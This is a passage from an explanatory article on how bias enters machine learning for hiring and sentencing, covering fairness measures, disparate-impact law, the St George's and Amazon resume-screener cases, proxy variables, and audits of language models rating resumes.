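# How bias enters machine learning systems used for hiring, sentencing and face recognition, and how explanation helps trace it

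## What a biased prediction is and how it is measured

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Employers use it to sort job applications, courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and police forces use it to compare a face in one photograph with a large collection of faces. In all three settings, such systems have treated some groups worse than others. For example, Amazon dropped a resume screener that had learned to mark down women, and COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, set off a long dispute over its treatment of Black defendants. Researchers usually call this subject algorithmic bias. Studying it involves showing that a system puts a group at a disadvantage and, separately, finding out why.

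### How a predictive model works

Developers start with a set of past cases. Each case has inputs, such as an applicant's college and years of experience, and a label, meaning the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict: "hired", say, or "rearrested within two years". A fitting step then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the labels. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, give least squares as a simple example. The computer looks for the scoring rule $r$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

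$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r(x_i) - y_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the inputs of case $i$, and $y_i$ for its label, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. If police rearrested a defendant, the label is 1, so a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, while a score of 0.3 adds 0.49. Given unlimited data, the best possible score for a person is the share of people with the same inputs who had the outcome.

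The sum does not measure fairness or whether the labels are correct. If the label "good employee" comes from managers who underrate women, the rule with the smallest error will underrate women too.

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. This choice is a judgment about harm, even if it looks technical, because the sensible threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a false alarm does harm $a$ and a miss does harm $b$. For a person whose chance of having the outcome is $p$, flagging does $(1-p)a$ harm on average and not flagging does $pb$, so flagging does less harm when $p$ is above $a/(a+b)$. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.8.

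In face recognition, the examples are photographs, the labels record who is in them, and the score measures how alike two faces are. The threshold determines whether a search returns a match.

Then a person or a fixed rule acts on the output. An employer's software may automatically reject everyone below the threshold, while a judge sees a risk score alongside the rest of the file and can follow, discount or ignore it.

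### Two meanings of "bias"

Statisticians call an estimate biased if its average differs from the true value. In the textbook's *Introduction*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of Amazon's delivery estimates. If these were always a few hours too early, they would be statistically biased, even if the errors were unrelated to any social group.

The other sense, at issue in hiring, sentencing and policing, is a systematic disadvantage to a group. In the textbook's example, again about Amazon, the reporters David Ingold and Spencer Soper looked in 2016 at the neighbourhoods the company had chosen for free same-day delivery. In many US cities, these neighbourhoods took in more than twice as large a share of the white population as of the Black population. Amazon replied that it had chosen them based on cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. That may well be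 true, and a disparity does not show that anyone intended it. Hardly anyone would have minded a system that happened to favour odd-numbered ZIP codes, so it also matters whether a disparity does harm and whether there is a good enough reason for it.

A model can be unbiased in the first sense and still be biased in the second. For example, a score might predict rearrest correctly on average in a city where police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct. The score would still overstate how dangerous members of the more heavily policed group are.

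### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law makes a different distinction, between using a protected attribute (such as race, sex, age or disability) and producing unequal results without using it. British and European lawyers call these direct and indirect discrimination, while American lawyers call them disparate treatment and disparate impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, traces the second idea to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company had made jobs conditional on a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the lack of intent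 did not make the requirements lawful. A disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, now has three steps: the worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

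Even after a developer deletes the column for race or sex, other inputs can act as proxies, carrying information about a protected attribute without naming it. A single proxy may be very weak, but many together can be strong. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that, in the United States, visiting the website Pinterest once had a small correlation with being a woman, far too small to identify anyone's gender. Suppose, though, that a classifier has many inputs that are independent of one another and follow bell curves, with averages that differ between men and women by a fifth of a standard deviation. It can predict a person's sex correctly about 54% of the time from one such input, and about 84% of the time from 100. If sex helps to predict the label, the fitted model will tend to recover that information from the remaining columns.

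Deleting the proxies as well is not an obvious fix, because some of them are relevant to the job. For example, the age at which someone began programming correlates with gender in the United States, but it also reflects their programming experience.

### Five measures from one table

Suppose an employer tests a screening model by hiring all 200 applicants for a trial period, whatever the model recommended, and learning who can do the job. The numbers are invented.

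| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Can do the job | 50 | 40 |
| Can do the job, and the model picks them | 40 | 24 |
| Cannot do the job | 50 | 60 |
| Cannot do the job, but the model picks them | 10 | 6 |

Five measures follow from these counts. They differ mainly in whom they count in the denominator.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
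| Base rate | Able applicants, out of all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Selection rate | Applicants the model picks, out of all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| False positive rate | Unable applicants the model picks, out of all unable applicants | 10/50 = 20% | 6/60 = 10% |
| False negative rate | Able applicants the model passes over, out of all able applicants | 10/50 = 20% | 16/40 = 40% |
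| Positive predictive value | Able applicants among the picks, out of all picks | 40/50 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |

Overall accuracy gives almost no sign that this model may be biased against group B, since the model is right about 80 people in group A and 78 in group B. Positive predictive value gives no sign of it, since four in five of the model's picks work out in either group, and the vendor could truthfully advertise that. But an able applicant from group B is twice as likely to be rejected as one from group A. When base rates differ, a model generally cannot equalise all of these measures at once, so people who disagree about whether it is fair may be reading the same table correctly.

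The base rate may also be inaccurate. Real employers have labels only for the people they hired, and those labels depend on managers' opinions, whereas the invented employer gave everyone a trial and judged them accurately.

Whether a positive prediction is good for the person also depends on the setting. In hiring, the model selects people for something they want, so a false negative is a lost opportunity. In sentencing, it labels people as dangerous, so a false positive may keep someone in jail who would have committed no crime.

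### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have a rule of thumb for selection rates in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law. Under the guidelines, still in effect in 2024 (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The model in the table falls below that threshold, since 30% divided by 50% is 0.6.

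The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If each group had only ten applicants, and the model picked five from one and three from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance could easily produce that gap. A large employer that picks 50% of one group and 45% of another, with 10,000 applicants in each, passes at 0.9, although the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The guidelines let regulators treat such a gap as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The ratio can also miss large differences in rejection rates when almost everyone is selected. Selection rates of 98% and 90% pass comfortably, yet the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's.

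The rule's legal standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers even. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outscored the others. On this view, unequal results matter only as evidence of hidden intent. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the older view from *Griggs* that an unnecessary barrier is wrong whatever the motive. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that this law is one of the few tools that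 already apply to automated hiring.

The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate impact claims, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines in December 2026.

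### What an audit shows and what it leaves open

One kind of audit compares rates across groups, but the groups may differ in ways the auditor cannot see. A paired test avoids this problem by submitting inputs that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute, such as the name on a resume.

The best-known precursor of these tests, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), tested human employers with paper resumes. It built on British experiments that go back to 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious resumes in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They chose names from Massachusetts birth certificates that were much more common among either white or Black babies, and dropped any that people in a Chicago street survey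 did not associate with the expected race. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker resumes, and one of each kind, chosen at random, had an African-American-sounding name.

Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15. A white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else about the applicants can account for the gap. Earlier studies that sent trained actors to interviews could not rule out other causes, since two actors are never quite alike and the actors knew the purpose of the study.

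*Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that the gap could reflect either employers' dislike of Black applicants or their use of race as a sign of lower productivity. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that the names were signalling social class instead. They also found that better credentials helped Black applicants less than white ones, and that the gap was much the same across occupations and industries. They concluded that existing economic theories of discrimination did a poor job of explaining all these findings together.

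Software is easier to test than a human recruiter, because a tester can submit the same resume thousands of times with only the name changed, which a recruiter would soon notice. The test can show that the name affects the result, but not why. In the invented table, group B's high false negative rate could come from managers' unfair ratings, from a shortage of group B examples, or from an input such as college that stands in for group membership. Each cause would produce the same counts but need a different repair. The cause can also matter in court. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that workers cannot rely on raw disparities and must identify the specific practice behind them. That is hard if, as Burrows warns, nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain a rejection.

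Explanation methods address this second question. An explanation is an account of which inputs or internal parts of a model produced its output, and researchers call the methods for producing one interpretability. The *Introduction* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describes a model of pneumonia risk that had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because hospitals were more likely to admit asthmatic patients for care. The rule would have passed an accuracy check on those records, but someone who could read it would know not to send asthmatic patients home.

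A biased prediction has five main possible sources. The labels may reflect past prejudice, or they may record arrests when the developer meant to measure crimes. The training examples may include too few members of a group for the model to learn from. The inputs may contain proxies for group membership, the threshold may distribute errors unevenly across groups, and the people who use the output may trust it more for some groups than for others.

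## Resume screeners trained on past hiring decisions

Employers rarely know which of their past applicants could have done the job, but they know whom they hired. Developers of screening software therefore often use "hired" as the label. A model trained on that label predicts what the employer's recruiters would have decided.

To build such a model, a developer collects several years of applications and the hiring decisions made on them, and turns each resume into numbers, for example a column for every word, with a 1 if the resume contains it and a 0 if not. Training then gives each word a weight. If recruiters hired people with a certain word on their resumes less often than otherwise similar people without it, training lowers that word's weight to bring the model's scores closer to the recruiters' decisions. This happens whether those applicants lacked a skill or the recruiters disliked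 women. The model scores a new application by adding up the weights of its words, so the score reflects the recruiters' opinions of earlier applicants with similar resumes.

A standard accuracy test won't reveal bias that the model learned from recruiters. Developers usually set aside some past decisions and check how often the model agrees with them, but the same recruiters made those decisions. If the recruiters were prejudiced, a model that copies the prejudice will do better on the test than one that doesn't.

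### The St George's admissions program

This happened at a London medical school well before modern machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, began writing a program to do the first round of admissions, in which staff read the written applications and chose whom to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, that round eliminated about three-quarters of applicants, and about 70% of those who passed it received an offer.

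Franglen fitted his program to staff decisions by hand, a step that is now automated. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how he analysed the way staff made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth.

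In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass an administrator using the program and asked him to enter the same applicant twice. In *A racist episode – a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that the applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. Higher scores were worse, so the first version would get an interview and the second would be rejected. According to IEEE Spectrum, the later inquiry found penalties of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman, which fits the 18-point difference in Collier's improvised paired test.

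Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988). As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their race or sex.

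Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected existing bias. The makeup of the student body would not have revealed the bias, because St George's admitted a higher proportion of ethnic minority students than most London medical schools. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains how this was possible despite the bias. Many non-Caucasian entrants had the grades and got in through clearing instead, the late round that fills leftover places once exam results are out. Among non-Caucasian entrants, 37% had come in this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants.

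### Amazon's experimental tool

Reuters made the best-known modern case public in October 2018. Its report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built software to rate job candidates from one to five stars. They made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes. They trained the models on ten years of resumes sent to Amazon, mostly by men.

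By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down resumes that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing various programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". If nearly every applicant lists the same programming languages, those words cannot distinguish the people a company chose from the people it turned down, so the model has to rely on other differences between the resumes.

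Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but the sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways of sorting people. By the start of 2017 the company had disbanded the team, only partly because of gender bias. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, and executives lost hope in the project.

Amazon declined to discuss the technical problems and said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations, which Amazon did not dispute, but never relied on them alone. Nobody has published the size of the penalties, so although the case is good evidence of how such a model can go wrong, it gives little indication of how many women were affected, if any.

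The report also did not specify what outcome the models had learned to predict. It attributed the bias to the fact that most of the resumes came from men, but whether that imbalance is enough to cause bias depends on which outcome was used as the label.

### Why deleting the gender column fails

Suppose 1,000 men and 200 equally qualified women applied to a company in past years. Reviewers hired 200 of the men (20%) and 20 of the women (10%). A developer deletes the gender column and fits a model to these decisions.

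However, the word "women's" appears in 80 of the women's resumes, or 40%, and in none of the men's. Reviewers hired eight of those 80 applicants, or 10%. They hired 212 of the other 1,120 applicants (200 of the 1,000 men and 12 of the 120 women), or 18.9%. The model therefore learns to lower a resume's score by almost nine percentage points if it contains the word, even though the word has no connection with ability.

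The developer notices and deletes "women's" as well. But suppose half the women and a tenth of the men wrote "volunteered" somewhere. Of these 100 women and 100 men, reviewers hired 10 + 20 = 30, or 15%. Of the 1,000 people who did not write it, they hired 190, or 19%. So the model scores resumes with "volunteered" four percentage points lower. While the model could also use "women's", this penalty was smaller, about three points if women who wrote "volunteered" were as likely as other women to write "women's". Deleting the stronger proxy made the model rely more on the weaker one.

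A threshold can turn a gap of a few points into a large difference in who gets interviewed. Suppose the company interviews everyone who scores above 18%.

| Inputs the model can use | Women who get an interview | Men who get an interview | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0 of 200 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 |
| "women's" and "volunteered" | 60 of 200 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.33 |
| "volunteered" only | 100 of 200 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.56 |
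| Neither word | 200 of 200 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1 |

Removing each proxy helps women, but the ratio stays well below four-fifths until the last one is removed. Every applicant then has the same score, 18.3%, so the model is useless for choosing between them.

The pattern has a simple formula. Let $w(x)$ be the share of women among people whose resumes have the inputs $x$. If gender is the only thing that affected the reviewers' decisions, the best-fitting score is

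$$\text{score}(x) = 0.20 - 0.10 \times w(x)$$

Everyone with "women's" on their resume is a woman, so $w(x)$ is 1 and the score is 10%. Half of those who wrote "volunteered" are women, so the score is 15% when that word is the only input. The 0.10 is the difference between the reviewers' hiring rates for men and women. The more strongly a resume suggests that its author is a woman, the lower it scores, whether or not the data contain a gender column.

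Removing a protected attribute therefore does not remove its influence if the labels depend on it and other inputs predict it. Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness", usually when criticising it.

Applied to Amazon, the formula gives a gap of zero, and so no penalty for the word "women's", if reviewers hired 20% of the men and 20% of the women who applied, even with five male applicants for every woman. If Amazon trained its models to predict who was hired, a shortage of female applicants could not by itself have caused the penalty, and the past decisions must have favoured men in some way. If the models instead scored applicants on their resemblance to past candidates, the shortage might have been enough.

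Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the general result on real datasets by deliberately corrupting the labels. To measure the strength of the proxies, they trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. They scored this model by AUC, the chance that it gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a dataset about who earns more than $50,000, the AUC for gender was 0.93. When the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap between women's and men's false negative rates, measured against the true labels, grew from 8 percentage points to 21. When they relabelled all of them, the gap reached 55 points.

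In an employment dataset, the AUC for predicting ethnicity was only 0.68, and relabelling every employed person in the disadvantaged group as not employed widened the gap only from 5 points to 9. The datasets differ in other ways, but Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxies from each dataset one at a time, and incorrect labels did less damage after each removal.

### How well resumes predict gender

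Resumes can reveal gender even after names and obviously gendered words are removed. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) drew on 709,000 resumes from eight US technology firms. The researchers matched each man with a woman who had the same degree and field of study, similar skills and about the same experience, because men and women tend to have different occupations, which would make gender too easy to predict. They then removed names, email addresses, links, hobbies and a list of gendered words such as "waitress" and "sorority". A simple model based on word frequencies still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.75, and a language model, which can also pick up context and style, reached 0.82.

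Feature attribution, which divides a prediction among its inputs, showed which words in a resume led the model to predict the applicant's gender. "Scout", "sergeant" and "forklift" suggested a man, while "ballet", "receptionist" and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, suggested a woman. Men's resumes were more likely to include the verbs "founded" and "competed", and women's were more likely to include "organized" and "volunteered". Someone listing gendered words to delete would not think of most of these.

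Deleting gender cues still helps somewhat. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used 24,000 synthetic resumes, each with two suitability scores, one fair and one deliberately biased by gender. They trained models on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would, and used the fair ones to check the results. With the original biographies, nine versions of the model found 90–98% of the men who belonged in the top 100, but only 35–47% of the women. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and titles, the models found 78–86% of the men and 61–71% of the women. Separate models could still distinguish men from women 75–80% of the time, down from at least 97%. Deletion alone would probably leave a larger gap, because the researchers also tuned the scoring models to keep men's and women's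 scores similar.

Another remedy trains a second part of the network to predict gender, while adjusting the shared part to make that prediction harder. In tests, this narrowed the gap on the original biographies, but less than deleting the explicit words did, and its effect on the cleaned biographies was inconsistent.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that in German resumes written by language models, gender was still easy to infer after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, but ethnicity was hard to infer. This may not hold for resumes people write themselves, where colleges, languages and addresses might reveal ethnicity.

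### When a proxy is also relevant

The usual objection to deleting every proxy for gender is that some are relevant to the job. "Captain of the women's chess club", for example, suggests an applicant's gender but also describes leadership experience. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict which applicants had received a callback, and measured its accuracy as they removed more gendered words. They could lower the AUC for predicting gender to about 0.7 without making the screening model less accurate. Removing more words made it less accurate, and it was useless by the time gender was almost undetectable.

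This supports the objection less than it seems to. The researchers judged the screening model by how well it agreed with the firms' past callbacks. If those callbacks were biased, some of the lost accuracy came only from the model copying the bias less well. Removing thousands of words must also have removed real information about skills, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

In principle, comparing people of the same gender separates features that only stand in for gender from those that carry information of their own. In the worked example, reviewers hired 10% of the women with "women's" on their resumes and 10% of the women without it. The word adds nothing once gender is known, so it was only a stand-in. The age at which someone began programming does carry information of its own if early starters do better at the job among women as well as among men.

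Many inputs do both, and a developer can try to keep only the useful part. One way is to include gender when fitting the model, then enter the same gender for every applicant when scoring. In the worked example, the fit would assign the entire ten-point gap to gender, so the penalties on "women's" and "volunteered" would disappear. An input that predicts success within each gender would keep its weight. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) similarly advises blocking a proxy's unjustified influence on the decision instead of trying to eliminate every proxy.

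This requires the employer to know applicants' gender, but an employer following the usual advice about blind screening wouldn't collect it. Lowry and Macpherson noted the same irony in 1988, when the Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about race to the application form so that someone could check for discrimination.

The comparison also requires a trustworthy label. Reviewers might prefer women whose resumes look conventionally masculine over other equally able women. The word "executed" would then predict hiring even among women, and the comparison would wrongly make it look relevant. To rule that out, the employer needs an outcome that the reviewers' preferences did not influence, such as a fair measure of job performance.

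### Using a different label

Some employers have trained models on what happened after the first screening. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The model was trained to predict who would pass the interviews and get an offer, regardless of whom the screeners had picked. During the experiment, its decisions overrode those of the human screeners at random. Candidates selected only by the model were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview than those selected by both the model and the screeners. Using the model also led the company to hire more women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

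Cowgill's explanation is that the old screeners were inconsistent as well as biased. They occasionally interviewed someone they would normally have turned down, and when such people did well, the model could learn from it. If screeners consistently reject a group, the records contain no successes from that group and the model will codify the bias. On this account, Franglen was wrong to hope to remove inconsistencies from admissions at St George's, because his program copied the past choices and also removed the occasional lucky exception.

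The experiment also shows that inspecting a model's weights can mislead. A model can penalise inexperienced applicants and still help them, if the human screeners it replaces penalised them more.

Training a model on a later outcome, such as whether interviewed applicants were hired, doesn't guarantee a fairer result. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested such a model using records from a Fortune 500 company. It estimated that 32% of the applicants the model selected for interview would have been hired, compared with 10% of those recruiters selected. But the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected would have fallen from 9.4% to 4.2%. A second model gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, often because the company had seen few similar applicants. It would have raised that share to 24.3%, with an estimated hiring rate of 27%.

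When Li and colleagues deleted race, ethnicity and gender from this second model, the Black and Hispanic share dropped to 14%. That was still above the recruiters' figure, but the deletion hurt the people it is supposed to protect, because it removed some of the information the model used to identify these applicants as unfamiliar.

Even the hiring outcome is only a substitute for job performance. In a small group of hires with performance ratings, the researchers found that a model built to imitate the recruiters gave lower scores to those who later earned top ratings. They warn that this group may be unrepresentative. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had ratings, too few to train an accurate model of performance.

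## Language models that read resumes

St George's and Amazon each built a screener from their own past applications. An employer can now give resumes to a general language model instead, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer trains such a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In the second, preference training, the developer adjusts the model to give answers that people like, often by asking people to compare pairs of answers and training the model to produce more of the kind they chose. The employer supplies only a prompt, which usually contains instructions, a job description and a resume.

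The model learned its associations between names and jobs from text written by people outside the firm. It was never trained on the firm's hiring decisions, so it can't have learned bias from a prejudiced recruiter there. Preference training may have weakened those associations, left them unchanged or overcorrected them. If the model marks an applicant down, the next employer they apply to may use the same model.

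### Ranking by text similarity

The cheaper way to screen with a language model is to measure how closely each resume resembles the job description. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers. Its developers start from an ordinary language model and train it further on pairs of texts, so that related texts end up with similar numbers. The software scales each list so that its squares add up to 1, and then computes the similarity between a resume $r$ and a job description $d$:

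$$\text{sim}(r, d) = \sum_{k} r_k d_k$$

Here $r_k$ and $d_k$ are the numbers in position $k$ of the two lists. Identical lists score 1. A recruiter reads the resumes with the highest scores. The name at the top of a resume slightly changes the resume's numbers, so it can move the applicant up or down the ranking even though nobody asked the model about race or gender.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models with 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave each resume a first name associated with Black men, Black women, white men or white women, followed by Williams, a surname shared by similar numbers of Black and white Americans. For each job description, they took the top-scoring tenth of resumes and checked whether each group appeared equally often.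 White names appeared significantly more often in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names were favoured in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. In tests comparing Black men with white men, the models favoured white men every time. These percentages show how consistently the models favoured a group, but not by how much.

The race result depended on how the researchers chose the names. They first picked white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to match the ratio of the two populations. When they switched to names that were equally common, Black names were ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent advantage of white names may have been an advantage of common names. That doesn't help an applicant with a rare name, but someone trying to repair the model would need to know whether it favored names for being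 white or for being common.

### Asking about a candidate

Employers can also ask the model to rate a candidate from 0 to 100, say whether to interview them, or recommend what to pay them. Most of the recent audits test this use, and many have found an advantage for women.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious resumes with randomly assigned qualifications and names. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, and many gave Black men lower scores than similar white men. Compared with white men, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower, according to the researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

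If an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants, these small differences raise a Black woman's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

A study of Japanese resumes found the same advantage for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) converted 60 American resumes to the standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 pairs of male and female names. Across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, a female name raised a resume's score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and too small to distinguish from chance for Llama 3.3. Female names also raised scores for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan.

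In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 real resumes to seven models. The experiments come from a 2024 thesis, so the models are now old. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same resume, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average. The largest gap was in one industry, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across industries, the gap was under three cents.

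In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also found a pay gap, using 2,484 resumes and five mostly older models. They prepared male and female versions of each resume with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by 1% to 2.8%. But the versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, because people often describe men and women that way. In a follow-up with 300 resumes, the researchers swapped the names and the descriptions separately. The stereotypically male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions, whoever's name was on the resume, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four.

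### A comparison by a vendor

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data. All four authors work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs and counted a candidate as selected if the score reached the model's median. Match Score had an AUC of 0.85 for predicting which candidates had succeeded, against at most 0.77 for the general models. The racial group with the lowest selection rate was selected at 96% of the highest group's rate under Match Score and at 64% to 81% under the general models, eight of which failed the four-fifths rule.

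Eightfold's software had removed the names, and different groups had different resumes, so this wasn't a paired test and the gaps could reflect qualifications, proxies or both. They are also weak evidence about the Black-white gap that other audits measure. GPT-4o's ratio of 77% comes from selecting 59% of Native American applicants and 77% of Asian applicants. It selected 66% of Black applicants and 69% of white applicants, a ratio of 96%.

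The accuracy comparison also needs some caution. The label was whether the candidate had got an on-site interview, an offer or a job. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they made those decisions, the product would look more accurate than it is.

### Why the audits disagree

One popular explanation is that older models favour white men and newer ones don't. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, provide the best evidence for it. They asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real US job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose the white applicant 953 times and the Black applicant 443 times, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. A field experiment with human recruiters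 at 108 large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap between Black and white names. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

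However, this comparison includes only one older model, GPT-3.5, and other audits of that model had different results. Wang and Wu (2024) found in *JobFair* that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry that study covered.

| Audit of GPT-3.5 | What the model had to produce | Gender favoured |
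|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | A score from 0 to 100 | Women |
| Wang and Wu | A score | Women |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a callback | Men |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | A salary offer | Men |
| Keita and colleagues | A salary estimate | Men |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of the disagreement between audits, and the audits also used different resumes and names. But the model's age can't be the whole explanation if audits of the same model disagree. The kind of answer requested matters in at least one case, since Gerszberg and colleagues got opposite results for hiring and pay from the same models and resumes.

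Models may favour minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalise them when ranking several side by side. An earlier study of charitable aid found this pattern. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether it holds for hiring, lending and medical triage, using five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests asking the models to rate applications from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, or rank four at a time.

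The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned tests found a significant difference between groups after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, applicants with Black-sounding names were rated about 0.05 points higher, but that difference was not significant after the correction. Names also made almost no difference to yes-or-no decisions. The models accepted 56% of applicants, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points between groups.

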